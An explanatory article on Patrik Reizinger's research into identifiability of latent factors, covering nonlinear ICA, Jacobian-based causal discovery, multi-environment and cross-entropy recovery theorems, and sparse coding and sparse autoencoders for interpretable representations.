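# Patrik Reizinger on identifiability and sparse codes for interpretable representations

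## Who is Patrik Reizinger, and what is identifiability?

Patrik Reizinger is a machine-learning researcher who studies identifiability, the question of when a trained model must recover the hidden factors that produced its data. He earned his bachelor's and master's degrees in electrical engineering at the Budapest University of Technology and Economics, where he wrote his master's thesis on attitude control for CubeSats, a type of very small satellite. In April 2021 he began a doctorate in Tübingen under Wieland Brendel, Ferenc Huszár, Matthias Bethge and Bernhard Schölkopf. He says he wants to explain how and why deep learning works, and he thinks current machine-learning theory is inadequate for this. He wrote nearly all of his papers with coauthors.

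Sources differ on whether Reizinger has finished his PhD. His own site described him as a final-year PhD student in June 2026, while as of December 2026 Mila, the Quebec AI institute he visited in late 2025, lists him as a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Tübingen. Mila already listed him that way in April, so its listing is weak evidence that he has since finished, and his own description is the safer one for mid-2026. He is also interested in AI-assisted research. *Skills, Benchmarks, and Verification Are What AI-Assisted Research Needs*, a 2026 workshop paper he co-wrote, proposes a marketplace for AI research workflows that users can compare and check.

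### Hidden factors and what it means to recover them

A photograph of a red car depends on the type of object, its colour, its position and the lighting. Identifiability theory treats these as latent factors, hidden variables z = (z₁, …, z_d), and assumes a data-generating process that draws z from some distribution and turns it into observed data x = g(z). Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirically Grounded Identifiability Theory Will Accelerate Self-Supervised Learning Research*, compare g to a virtual renderer, which takes "car", "red" and a position as inputs and outputs an image. The learner receives only the images. A neural network f maps each image x to a vector of activations f(x), its representation of x.

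Applying the renderer g and then the network f gives a map from the true factors to the activations, h = f∘g, or h(z) = f(g(z)). This map fully describes how the network encodes the factors. Requiring h to leave the factors unchanged would be too strict. Colour, for example, can be described by RGB or by HSV (hue, saturation, value), and a renderer could produce identical images from either, so no dataset could reveal which one it used. The theory therefore first fixes a class G of changes to count as harmless. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026), which has Reizinger as last author, uses the standard definition, in which f identifies the latent factors up to G if f∘g = h for some h in G.

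An identifiability theorem has to establish this for every f that fits the data perfectly. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, define identifiability at the global optimum of the training loss. Most identifiability theorems also assume infinite data. Reizinger and Balestriero's position paper lists both idealisations among the gaps between theory and practice.

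The definition also requires more than agreement between networks, since two training runs could produce matching representations that both misrepresent the factors. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* distinguishes statistical identifiability, which is consistency across runs, from structural identifiability, which is alignment with an unobserved ground truth. Reizinger's theorems concern alignment with the ground truth.

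Statisticians have an older definition, which makes it easier to see how recovery can fail. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a model identifiable if different parameter values always give different distributions of data. In their counterexample, a computer simulates a coin toss by drawing a number from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and printing "heads" if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so it is about 84% both when μ and σ are 1 and when they are 5. Even a billion tosses would only let us estimate the ratio very precisely, not determine μ.

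### Why Gaussian factors cannot be recovered

The same thing happens with latent factors. Suppose a scene has two of them, z₁ for an object's horizontal position and z₂ for its brightness, and let each follow a standard Gaussian (mean 0, variance 1), independently of the other. Their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) · exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2).

This depends on the factors only through z₁² + z₂², the squared distance from the origin, so its contours are circles. Now rotate the axes by an angle θ:

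u₁ = z₁ cos θ + z₂ sin θ
u₂ = −z₁ sin θ + z₂ cos θ

Rotation preserves distance, so u₁² + u₂² = z₁² + z₂², and u₁ and u₂ are also independent standard Gaussians. For any renderer g that takes z, there is another that takes u, undoes the rotation and then applies g. Both produce the same distribution of images. Even an infinite dataset determines only that distribution, so the learner has no basis for preferring position and brightness to their mixtures at θ = 45°, (position + brightness)/√2 and (brightness − position)/√2.

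For linear mixing, x = Az, counting the unknowns leads to the same answer. A two-by-two mixing matrix A has four entries. Mean and covariance fully describe Gaussian data, and a two-by-two covariance matrix has only three distinct entries, so one unknown is left over, the angle of rotation. Users of factor analysis, the classical statistical method for finding hidden variables, have faced this "factor rotation" problem for decades.

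### How linear ICA escapes

Independent component analysis (ICA) avoids this problem by assuming that the factors are *not* Gaussian. If z₁ and z₂ are instead uniform between −1 and 1, their scatter plot fills a square. Rotating it by 45° turns the square into a diamond. The new coordinates are no longer independent, because u₂ must be zero when u₁ is at either extreme. Only rotations by multiples of 90° keep the coordinates independent, and those just swap the factors or flip their signs.

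Pierre Comon published the general statement in 1994, building on theorems that Darmois and Skitovich proved in the 1950s. If the mixing is linear and invertible, the factors are independent, and at most one of them is Gaussian, then the data determine the factors up to order, scale and sign. No method could do better, because the data stay the same if you double a factor and halve the matching column of A, reorder the factors along with the columns, or move a constant from a factor into an offset, as Forré (2026) explains in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*.

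Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short proof for smooth densities, and it shows where "at most one" comes from:

1. Standardise the variables, so that any rival set of factors u is related to z by an orthogonal matrix, u = Uz.
2. If the components of u are independent, their log-density is a sum of one-variable functions, so all its mixed second derivatives are zero.
3. In terms of z, the matrix of second derivatives is U D Uᵀ, where D is diagonal and its i-th entry is the second derivative of log pᵢ at zᵢ. By step 2, U D Uᵀ must be diagonal everywhere.
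4. If the entries of D all differ at some point, linear algebra leaves one possibility: U only reorders the coordinates and flips signs.

For a standard Gaussian, log pᵢ is quadratic and its second derivative is −1 everywhere. If every factor is Gaussian, D is minus the identity, and U D Uᵀ is minus the identity for *any* U, so step 4 doesn't apply. The argument still works with one Gaussian factor, because its entry stays at −1 while the others vary, and there is a point where all the entries differ. With two Gaussian factors, two entries are always equal, and a rotation between those factors doesn't change the distribution of the data.

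### Why nonlinear mixing undoes the result

Comon's theorem does not cover the cases that matter for neural networks, because an image is not a linear mixture of position and brightness. In 1999 Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed that when g is a general nonlinear function, independence is not enough to recover the factors, whatever their distributions.

The construction goes back to Darmois in 1952. Take two observed variables, x₁ and x₂. Keep x₁ as it is. Replace x₂ by its rank among all the cases that share the same x₁, as a fraction between 0 and 1:

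u₂ = F(x₂ | x₁),

where F is the conditional cumulative distribution function. Within any slice of cases with equal x₁, these ranks are spread uniformly from 0 to 1. That holds in every slice, so u₂ carries no information about x₁, and the two are independent. Together they also determine the data, since anyone who knows x₁ and the rank can work back to x₂. So (x₁, u₂) passes every test that the true factors would pass. And there was nothing special about x₁. The learner could have started from almost any smooth function of x₁ and x₂ and reached another valid answer. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) points out the absurd consequence: on independence alone, any observed variable (a single pixel, say) would qualify as an independent component.

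Non-Gaussian factors do not help when the model is nonlinear. Such a model can stretch each factor separately until it is Gaussian, rotate the pair, and stretch the results back to the original distributions. The resulting coordinates are independent, but each still mixes position with brightness. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that many popular generative networks also assume Gaussian latent variables, which brings back the plain rotation problem.

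The 1999 result leaves open whether trained networks find the true factors, but it shows that a perfect fit and independent outputs are no reason to believe that they have. Hyvärinen's own publication list describes the solution as "highly non-unique" for data without temporal structure, and adds that the 1999 paper restores uniqueness by strongly restricting the nonlinearity. Later theorems that guarantee recovery, including Reizinger's, also rely on some further assumption about the factors, the mixing or the available side information.

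### Two strengths of recovery

Theorems differ in how much they recover. Suppose a network's representation of the scene is

(a, b) = (z₁ + z₂, z₁ − z₂).

Together, a and b determine both factors, since z₁ = (a + b)/2 and z₂ = (a − b)/2, but neither a nor b is itself position or brightness. This is linear identifiability, which means recovery up to an invertible linear map. A stronger result is recovery up to permutation and scaling, where each coordinate matches exactly one factor, as in (3z₂, −z₁). For independent Gaussian factors under linear mixing, the rotation argument rules out the stronger result, so linear identifiability is the best a learner can achieve.

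Joshi and colleagues call codes like (a, b) "linearly entangled" and warn that a common measurement cannot detect the entanglement. Researchers often fit a linear regression from the representation to the true factors and report R², the share of variance explained. On (a, b), the regression finds the two formulas above, so R² is 1. R² is also 1 on (3z₂, −z₁). A high R² on its own is therefore evidence of linear recovery, but doesn't show that any coordinate stands for anything by itself.

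The stronger result has its own problem because it assumes there is a correct list of factors. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with a circuit in which current flows through a resistor. An observer could list temperature, resistance, current and voltage. But resistance depends on temperature, and voltage is current times resistance, so only two of the four can vary freely. A network can therefore encode just temperature and current without losing information, though it wouldn't be wrong to include a coordinate for voltage too. Which list counts as the ground truth depends on what the representation is for, and can't be determined from the representation itself.

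### What this means for reading a network's activations

Someone who inspects a trained network typically looks at a coordinate, or a direction in activation space, and asks what it represents. In the code (a, b), a alone is ambiguous because it is high for objects far to the right, for bright objects, and for objects that are moderately both. Editing has the same problem. Raising a by 1 while holding b fixed increases both the encoded position and the encoded brightness by ½. Changing only the position requires moving a and b together.

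How much this matters depends on what the person already knows. If they have a set of images with position labels, a linear regression will find the combination (a + b)/2, so linear recovery is enough. Anyone looking for concepts that nobody has thought of yet has no labels. Linear recovery then guarantees that the representation contains the factors, but it doesn't show which directions they lie along. Separating them takes some further principle. Klindt, O'Neill, Reizinger and colleagues (2025) rely on sparsity in *From superposition to sparse codes*, for the harder case in which a network holds more concepts than it has dimensions.

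The problem is worse without even linear recovery, because a second network could fit the same data equally well and arrange its activations quite differently. A finding about one network may then be specific to that training run and tell us little about the data. A readable label does not remove this doubt. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, another paper Reizinger co-wrote, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) write that features extracted from language models can be interpretable without being unique, and that a different set might have explained the same activations just as well.

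## What assumptions make hidden factors recoverable?

The 1999 impossibility result applies when the factors are independent, the mixing function can take any form, and all the data come from one fixed distribution. In four papers, Reizinger and his coauthors work out what a learner can recover when the mixing function is restricted, the data come from different environments, or class labels are available.

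### Factors that move the data in separate directions

In *Embrace the Gap* (2022), Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues try to explain why variational autoencoders (VAEs), a type of generative network, often find sensible factors without labels. A VAE has a decoder, which computes f(z) from latent variables z and adds Gaussian noise, and an encoder, which guesses the latent variables behind each data point x. The guess is a Gaussian with a separate mean and variance for every coordinate, so it can't express correlations between coordinates. Computing the exact likelihood of the data takes too much computation, so VAEs maximise a lower bound on it instead. The gap between the likelihood and this bound measures how far the encoder's guess is from the true posterior, the distribution of z given x.

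The main assumption is that the decoder is nearly deterministic, meaning that its noise is close to zero. The proof also needs an invertible decoder with as many outputs as latent variables, and an encoder flexible enough to make the best possible guess for every data point. Under these conditions, the encoder's mean approximately inverts the decoder, and the bound approaches the log-likelihood minus a penalty,

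c = Σₖ log ‖Jₖ‖ − log |det J|,

where Jₖ is the k-th column of the decoder's Jacobian, the direction in which the data move when factor k changes.

With two factors, |det J| is the area of the parallelogram that the two columns span, and the product of their lengths is the area it would have if they met at a right angle. The columns (1,0) and (1,1) have lengths 1 and √2 and determinant 1, so the penalty is c = log(√2/1) ≈ 0.35. For (1,0) and (0,1), c = 0, and it is also 0 for (1,0) and (0,5), because the penalty depends only on the angles between columns, not their lengths.

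The penalty arises because the encoder cannot express correlations. Near the deterministic limit, the true posterior is approximately a Gaussian with covariance proportional to (JᵀJ)⁻¹. For the slanted columns above, the two latent variables have a correlation of about −0.71, and even the best uncorrelated Gaussian differs from the posterior by 0.35, which is exactly the penalty. If the columns are orthogonal, the correlation and the penalty both vanish. Training therefore favours decoders in which each factor moves the data in a direction orthogonal to the others.

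Requiring the decoder's Jacobian to have orthogonal columns does not guarantee identifiability. The rotation argument for Gaussian factors still applies, since the decoders f(z) = z and f(z) = Rz, with R a rotation, both meet this condition and produce the same data. Outside the Gaussian case, orthogonality rules out the standard counterexamples from the 1999 literature. But in 2022 Reizinger and colleagues could cite a full proof only for narrower classes, such as conformal maps, which preserve angles. For the class as a whole, they could cite only a local result, roughly that you can't continuously deform the true decoder into a wrong one.

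The experiments fit the theory. On images of simple shapes, the best VAE's latent variables had correlations of 0.93 to 0.996 with the true positions, size and colour. When the researchers altered a synthetic mixing function so that its columns were no longer orthogonal, recovery got worse. They suspect that they succeeded on images because they chose data whose mixing was already roughly orthogonal. That seems right to me, because as I read the theorem, the penalty helps only if the true mixing has orthogonal columns.

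### Reading causes off a Jacobian

*Jacobian-based Causal Discovery with Nonlinear ICA* (2023), by Reizinger, Sharma and colleagues, is about what a learner can do with factors once it has recovered them. The aim is to find out which observed variables cause which. The model computes each variable from its direct causes and a noise term of its own. The noise terms are independent, and there are no causal loops or hidden common causes. Here the noise terms are the latent factors. Take

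x₁ = n₁
x₂ = 2x₁ + n₂.

Solving for the noise gives n₁ = x₁ and n₂ = x₂ − 2x₁. The Jacobian of this inverse map has one row per noise term and one column per observed variable:

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| n₁ | 1 | 0 |
| n₂ | −2 | 1 |

The −2 marks the causal edge from x₁ to x₂, and the 0 above the diagonal means that there is no edge back.

The inverse map is needed to distinguish direct causes from indirect ones. If we add a third variable, x₃ = 3x₂ + n₃, the forward map gives x₃ = 6n₁ + 3n₂ + n₃. The 6n₁ term could be mistaken for a direct effect of x₁ on x₃, although x₁ acts only through x₂. The inverse map gives n₃ = x₃ − 3x₂, which doesn't contain x₁. Researchers had used this idea for linear models since 2006, in a method called LiNGAM. Reizinger and colleagues proved that it also works for nonlinear models, provided that no effects cancel exactly.

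ICA returns the noise terms in an arbitrary order, which shuffles the rows of the table. Every variable depends on its own noise term, so the diagonal can't contain zeros. Swapping the two rows above would put a 0 there, so that order must be wrong. More generally, any graph without loops has an ordering that makes the Jacobian triangular, and the researchers proved that this is enough to undo the shuffling.

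The theorem assumes that some nonlinear ICA method has already recovered the noise terms, so it still needs an assumption that gets around the impossibility result. The experiments met this need by training on pairs of observations with similar noise terms, which an ordinary dataset doesn't provide. Performance also fell as the number of variables grew. On nonlinear models with the causal order given, the method classified 87% of possible edges correctly with eight variables, against 82% for a standard independence test, but with ten variables both were at about 64%. These figures may overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers set the smallest Jacobian entries to zero, which can require knowing how many edges there are. When the method had to find the causal order itself, it settled on a definite order in every nonlinear run with three variables, but in only 28% of runs with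 ten.

### Environments that differ

*Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024), by Reizinger, Guo and colleagues, looks at where the extra information can come from. A sequence of observations is exchangeable if reordering it never changes its joint probability. Suppose you draw a coin of unknown bias from a bag and toss it repeatedly. The order of heads and tails gives you no information about the bias, but the tosses aren't independent, since a run of heads makes heads more likely on the next toss. Bruno de Finetti proved in 1931 that every infinite exchangeable sequence can be described the same way, where a hidden parameter is drawn once and the observations are independent given that parameter. Independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) data are the special case in which the parameter never varies.

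Data from several environments fit this description if each environment draws its own parameters. For a cause X and an effect Y, one parameter controls the distribution of the cause, p(x), and another controls the mechanism, p(y|x). In what the paper calls cause variability, only p(x) changes between environments. For example, countries differ in their altitudes, but altitude affects temperature the same way everywhere. In mechanism variability, only p(y|x) changes. Two cities might have very similar populations but different local taxes, so similar people end up in different economic situations.

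In a single environment, "X causes Y" and "Y causes X" can fit the data equally well. Suppose Y = X + noise, where X and the noise are Gaussian and the noise has variance 1. X has variance 1 in one environment and 4 in another. Regressing Y on X gives a slope of 1 in both, but regressing X on Y gives 0.5 in the first and 0.8 in the second. The true model, in which X causes Y, can therefore explain both environments by changing only the distribution of X, while the reverse model has to change both the distribution of Y and how X depends on Y.

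The proof uses a related asymmetry between two observations from the same environment, such as two weather stations in one country. If you know station 1's altitude, also learning its temperature doesn't help you predict station 2's altitude. But if you know station 1's temperature, also learning its altitude helps you predict station 2's temperature, because the altitude is evidence of how mountainous the country is. The same pattern appears when only the mechanism varies. An earlier theorem by Siyuan Guo and colleagues assumed that both the cause and the mechanism vary, but Reizinger and colleagues showed that either one is enough. In simulations with 100 to 500 environments and two samples from each, the resulting test found the right structure nearly every time.

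Variation across environments also helps to recover the factors themselves. When position and brightness were both standard Gaussians, no learner could detect a 45° rotation of the two. In a second environment where the variance of position is 4, the same rotation gives coordinates with a covariance of −1.5, so a learner that requires independence in both environments can reject it. Time-contrastive learning, a 2016 method by Hyvärinen and Hiroshi Morioka, extends this idea to nonlinear mixing by training a network to classify which segment of the data each observation comes from. With d factors, it needs at least d + 1 environments whose parameters differ in d independent directions.

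Reizinger and colleagues recognised this as cause variability, with the factors as causes and the observation as their effect. They proved a corresponding guarantee for mechanism variability, in which the renderer changes instead of the factors. Doubling a factor's standard deviation is equivalent to keeping the factor unchanged and having the renderer multiply it by two, so the guarantee carries over. Mathematically, this only reassigns the source of the variation, but it could widen the choice of data. In brain imaging, for example, a researcher could scan patients with different conditions or measure one patient with several diagnostic methods.

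The theorem about causal direction covers only two variables. *On the identifiability of causal graphs with multiple environments* (2025) builds on the link between ICA and causal structure to show that graphs of any size can be identified from a constant number of environments if the noise is Gaussian. In both settings, environments that differ only slightly can satisfy the theorem's conditions, but recovering anything from them may take an enormous amount of data, and the theorem doesn't specify how much.

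### Class labels

Class labels can play the same role as environments. In the cross-entropy paper, on which Alice Bizeul and Attila Juhos share first authorship with him, Reizinger and colleagues prove that an ordinary classifier recovers the latent factors up to a linear map, under these assumptions:

- The factors z lie on the unit sphere in d dimensions. Each class c has a unit vector v_c, and its members cluster around that vector with density proportional to exp(κ v_c·z), where κ sets how tight the cluster is.
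- Classes are equally common, and the differences between class vectors span all d dimensions. This takes at least d + 1 classes.
- The generator g is continuous and injective, so different factors always give different data.
- The encoder f and a linear classifier with weights w_c reach the global minimum of the cross-entropy loss.

At that minimum, the predicted class probabilities equal the true ones, and so do the log-odds between any two classes a and b. The classifier's log-odds are β(w_a − w_b)·h(z), where h(z) = f(g(z)) and β is a learned scale. By Bayes' rule, the true log-odds are κ(v_a − v_b)·z. Therefore

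β(w_a − w_b)·h(z) = κ(v_a − v_b)·z.

We can choose d pairs of classes whose differences v_a − v_b are linearly independent and stack their equations as B h(z) = C z. C is invertible because these differences are linearly independent. The vectors Cz span all d dimensions, so B must be invertible too. The representation is therefore a linear function of the true factors, h(z) = B⁻¹C z.

In simulations with 100 classes and κ = 10, linear regression from the representation to the true factors had an R² of 99.8% for d = 5 but 82.1% for d = 20. With d = 5 and tighter clusters (κ = 50), R² fell to 65.5%. The theorem covers all three settings, so the shortfall must come from finite data and imperfect training. The researchers suggest that when clusters are tight, coarse features already bring the loss close to its minimum, and learning stalls.

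They also trained networks to classify objects in DisLib, a collection of image datasets with known factors, and checked how well a linear readout could predict factors that were not the training target. These are some of the correlations for a convolutional network, with raw pixels as the baseline:

| Dataset and factor | Raw pixels | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites, horizontal position | 0.92 | 0.99 |
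| Shapes 3D, object size | 0.21 | 0.99 |
| Cars 3D, elevation | 0.15 | 0.78 |
| MPI 3D (real photographs), vertical position | 0.44 | 0.71 |

The first row is weak evidence because position was already easy to read from the pixels. The result for object size is much more convincing. However, these networks had 512-dimensional representations, with far more dimensions than factors, whereas in the theorem the two numbers are equal.

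For natural photographs, the researchers used ImageNet-X, in which people labelled how images deviate from the norm, for example in pose or brightness. Linear readouts from two trained networks predicted most of these labels better than chance. Some labels, such as "darker" and "brighter", could also be read from untrained networks or raw pixels, so their readability can't be attributed to training. The labels are also only proxies for the true factors, which are unknown.

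### When the fit is only close to perfect

Real networks never quite reach the global minimum, and a nearly perfect fit does not guarantee nearly linear recovery. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that two models from a family that includes standard classifiers and language models can have almost the same output distribution, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, and still have very different representations. The researchers also observed this in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images.

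The proof of linearity requires the log-odds between classes to be right, but the loss barely depends on them when a class is very unlikely. Suppose the true probability that a certain cat photo shows a truck is one in a million, and the network estimates one in a billion. This error adds less than 0.00001 to the loss but changes the log-odds between "truck" and "cat" by about 6.9.

This weakens the theorem as an explanation of trained networks, though it still holds for perfect ones. Nielsen and colleagues found a different measure of distance under which close distributions imply similar representations, and in synthetic tests the distributions of wider networks were closer by that measure. So the choice of architecture may help make representations similar when a low loss alone does not ensure it.

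In a position paper published a few months earlier, Reizinger and Balestriero had already conceded that existing identifiability theory can't explain the success of self-supervised learning, in which networks learn from unlabelled data. They proposed extending the theory to cover finite data, training dynamics and inductive biases (preferences that come from the architecture, initialisation and optimiser). The simulation with κ = 50 shows why such an extension would be useful, since its data met every assumption and the network still missed about a third of the variance.

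## Can sparse codes separate the concepts that a network mixes?

The cross-entropy theorem allows each coordinate of a classifier's representation to mix several factors. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, posted in March 2025, David Klindt, Charles O'Neill, Reizinger, Harald Maurer and Nina Miolane propose a way to undo the mixing. They use identifiability theory to argue that activations are linear in the underlying concepts, and sparse coding to separate those concepts. Because nobody knows the true concepts, they check the result with interpretability scores. It is a perspective paper, and its central theorem and most of its evidence come from earlier work.

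### Adding an elephant to a pink ball

In a small test that opens the paper, the researchers had GPT-4 generate images of an elephant, a pink ball, and the two together, and ran each through ViT-B/16, a standard image-recognition network. They added the activation vectors of the first two images and compared the sum with the joint image's vector using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for orthogonal ones. They repeated the test with photographs of a dog, a cat, and both animals.

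Across ten such examples, the sum was closer to the joint vector than the two parts were to each other (p < 10⁻⁵). Raw pixels did not show this effect (p ≈ 0.88), so the network's additivity doesn't simply come from the images.

But this baseline is easy to beat. Suppose the two parts have a similarity of 0.3 with each other and 0.5 with the joint vector. Their sum then has a similarity of 0.62 with the joint vector, well above the baseline of 0.3, but an additive network would score 1. The test is therefore decent evidence that the parts contribute to the whole in this network, but much weaker evidence that the map from concepts to activations is linear. In one further example, the vector for "elephant" plus "pink ball" minus "ball" had a similarity of 0.92 with the vector for "pink elephant".

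### Two definitions of superposition

Paul Smolensky gave a formal definition of superposition in 1990. A representation Ψ is superpositional if the vector for a conjunction is the sum of the vectors for its parts:

Ψ(p₁ ∧ p₂) = Ψ(p₁) + Ψ(p₂).

Any continuous additive map is linear, so superposition in this sense just means that the representation is linear. A network that puts "elephant" on one axis and "ball" on another would meet this definition.

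Klindt, Reizinger and their coauthors add a geometric condition to their definition of superposition, which requires h = f∘g to be linear and at least two concepts to lie along non-orthogonal directions. Non-orthogonal directions are unavoidable when a network linearly encodes N concepts in M < N dimensions, but they can occur with fewer concepts too. The code (z₁ + z₂, z₁ − z₂) mixes two concepts linearly but isn't in superposition by this definition, because the concepts' directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are orthogonal.

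The journal version, *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026, Nature Machine Intelligence), has the same three steps. Its abstract describes superposition more narrowly, as the linear representation of more concepts than there are neurons, where the preprint's abstract referred to concepts that overlap linearly. The journal abstract also puts more weight on explaining why superposition arises, and specifies that the interpretability scores should rest on behavioural tasks.

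### How sparsity undoes the mixing

If the representation is linear, then y = Φz, where y holds the M activations, z holds the strengths of the N concepts, and each column of Φ is one concept's direction. When N is larger than M, infinitely many z produce the same y. Take two dimensions and three concepts, with "elephant" along (1, 0), "ball" along (0, 1) and "dog" along (0.6, 0.8). The activations (0.6, 0.8) could come from a dog at strength 1, or from an elephant at 0.6 and a ball at 0.8. Sparse coding selects the dog because it uses fewer active concepts. That answer would be wrong if the scene contained the elephant and the ball, so the method depends on scenes being sparse.

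In practice Φ is unknown as well. Sparse coding therefore learns a dictionary Θ, which stands in for Φ, together with a code ẑᵢ for each activation vector yᵢ, by minimising

Σᵢ ( ‖yᵢ − Θẑᵢ‖² + λ‖ẑᵢ‖₁ ), with every column of Θ of length 1.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total size of the code, which pushes most entries to zero, and λ sets the balance. Without the length constraint, the method could shrink the penalty by making the columns longer and the codes smaller. The algorithm alternates between finding the codes for a fixed dictionary and improving the dictionary for fixed codes. For this objective, finding the codes with a fixed dictionary is a convex problem, although the preprint describes it as non-convex. Learning the dictionary at the same time makes the whole problem hard.

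Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, describes when the codes are unique for a known Φ. Two codes with at most K active concepts each can differ in at most 2K entries. They can therefore produce the same activations only if Φ maps some non-zero vector with at most 2K entries to zero. A random Φ very probably avoids this when

M > K log(N/K),

leaving out constant factors. For a network with M = 4,096 dimensions and N = 1,000,000 concepts:

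- With K = 100 active concepts, the bound is 100 × ln(10,000) ≈ 921 dimensions, so they fit easily.
- With K = 1,000, it is 1,000 × ln(1,000) ≈ 6,908, so they don't fit.

The limit is about 545 active concepts. The omitted constant matters, but in simulations by Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, recovery began at roughly twice the bound, so the first case still fits. They also point out that the decoding has to be nonlinear. Reading the same 100 active concepts with a linear map would take about 20,000 dimensions. A linear probe can therefore fail to reliably read a concept that is linearly encoded.

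When the dictionary is unknown, older theorems guarantee that sufficiently sparse and varied data determine it up to the order and scale of its columns. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove a stronger version in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. If the true concepts occur in rich enough combinations, any smaller dictionary that describes every activation exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many entries at once. Their example is someone who often sees a tree by a sidewalk. A single word for the pair would save space, but describing a tree on its own would then take that word plus a second word for "no sidewalk".

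### Why sparse autoencoders fall short

Solving an optimisation problem for every activation vector is slow, so most researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE computes its code in one step,

ẑ = ReLU(Wy + β),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and a linear decoder reconstructs y from ẑ. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that such an encoder can't recover all sparse codes even where compressed sensing can. Before the ReLU, its N outputs are linear functions of only M numbers, which leaves it too little freedom.

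A two-dimensional example shows the difficulty. If three concepts have directions 120° apart, and at most two are active at a time, in positive amounts, then every activation vector lies between two neighbouring directions and has a unique code. One of the concepts, "elephant", is active throughout the two sectors next to its direction, which together cover 240°. But a single ReLU unit is active only on one side of a straight line, so for large activations it covers only 180°. It must therefore either stay off for some elephants or switch on when there are none.

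In synthetic tests with 16 concepts in eight dimensions, sparse coding recovered codes that correlated with the true ones over 10% better than an SAE's. On GPT-2, however, features from sparse coding and the ordinary SAE both had a median interpretability score of about 0.6, against 0.83 for an SAE with an extra hidden layer in its encoder. O'Neill and his coauthors suspect that they trained the sparse coding poorly.

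If SAEs found the network's true concepts, repeating the training should give the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same feature in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 features, shared 30% of them. Two trained on Pythia 160M, each with about 32,000 features, shared 42%. Even across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of features appeared in only one SAE. ReLU SAEs were more stable than TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest activations.

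The March 2025 preprint suggests that poor encoders might explain this instability. Later experiments by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, including Klindt, suggest that the dictionary is the main problem. Given the true dictionary, an iterative solver called FISTA recovered the codes almost perfectly with up to 10,000 concepts. Given an SAE's dictionary, it did no better than the SAE's own encoder, because the learned directions were wrong. Classical dictionary learning worked well with up to about 500 concepts, but at 10,000 its average correlation with the true concepts fell to about 0.3. A better encoder alone therefore won't fix the second step, and nobody has yet shown how to learn a good dictionary at the scale of the million-concept example.

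More training data makes SAE features more reproducible, but slowly. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to the reference, but only 2% of features matched strictly. With 50 million, 29% did. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has learned a stable set of concepts.

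### Scoring a code without knowing the truth

The third step needs a measure of success that doesn't require knowing the true concepts. Suppose a score between 0 and 1 measures how interpretable a feature is. The preprint assumes that a true concept scores 1 and any mixture of two concepts scores less. For example, a feature that responds only to elephants should be easier to understand than one that responds to elephants and balls. Reordering the features doesn't change their average score, but almost any other linear change mixes them and lowers it. The code with the highest average would then be the true one, except possibly for the order of its features.

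One way to obtain such scores is the word intrusion task. People see several words that a feature responds to strongly, plus one that doesn't belong, and try to find the intruder. The intruder is easy to spot in "one, two, three, elephant". According to *From superposition to sparse codes*, Brian Murphy and colleagues found in 2012 that people identified the intruder with 46.33% precision for dimensions from singular value decomposition, a classical way to compress word statistics, and 92.33% for sparse, non-negative dimensions.

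The preprint also gives a case where the task has no single answer. In "apple, orange, android", the intruder is "android" if the topic is fruit, but "orange" if it is operating systems. People work out the context from the whole list, so no fixed table of similarities between pairs of words can reproduce their judgements.

A bigger problem is that very different codes can all score well. Paulo and Belrose found that many features that appeared in only one training run were still easy to interpret. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs whose encoder or decoder stayed at or near its random starting values. These scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, and were about equal on editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). In one variant the decoder directions could still move by up to 37°,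 which may be enough to learn something useful. Even so, a high score is weak evidence that a code contains the true concepts.

### Where the first two steps fail to meet

Sparse recovery assumes that only a few concepts are active at a time and that there are more concepts than dimensions. The cross-entropy theorem instead assumes that the factors are spread over a whole sphere and that there are as many dimensions as factors. The preprint acknowledges both mismatches.

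The theorem's assumptions matter because they exclude the paper's opening example if "elephant" and "pink ball" are perpendicular unit vectors. The sum of those vectors has length √2, so it lies off the unit sphere that the theorem assumes.

A further difficulty is that a network with M < N can't reach the perfect fit the theorem requires if the classes depend on all N factors. The proof sets the classifier's log-odds, B h(z), equal to the true log-odds, C z. But C z then varies in N dimensions, while B h(z) can vary in only M.

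This could be repaired by letting the classes depend on only M combinations of the factors. The same algebra then gives h(z) = B⁻¹C z, where C has M rows and N columns, the form y = Φz that sparse coding needs. But this matrix would also have to map different sparse codes to different representations, and the classification task doesn't ensure that. The preprint lists the extension to lower-dimensional representations as an open problem. For now, the claim that networks hold many concepts in linear superposition rests on experiments like the one with the elephant, and the theorem covers only a related case.

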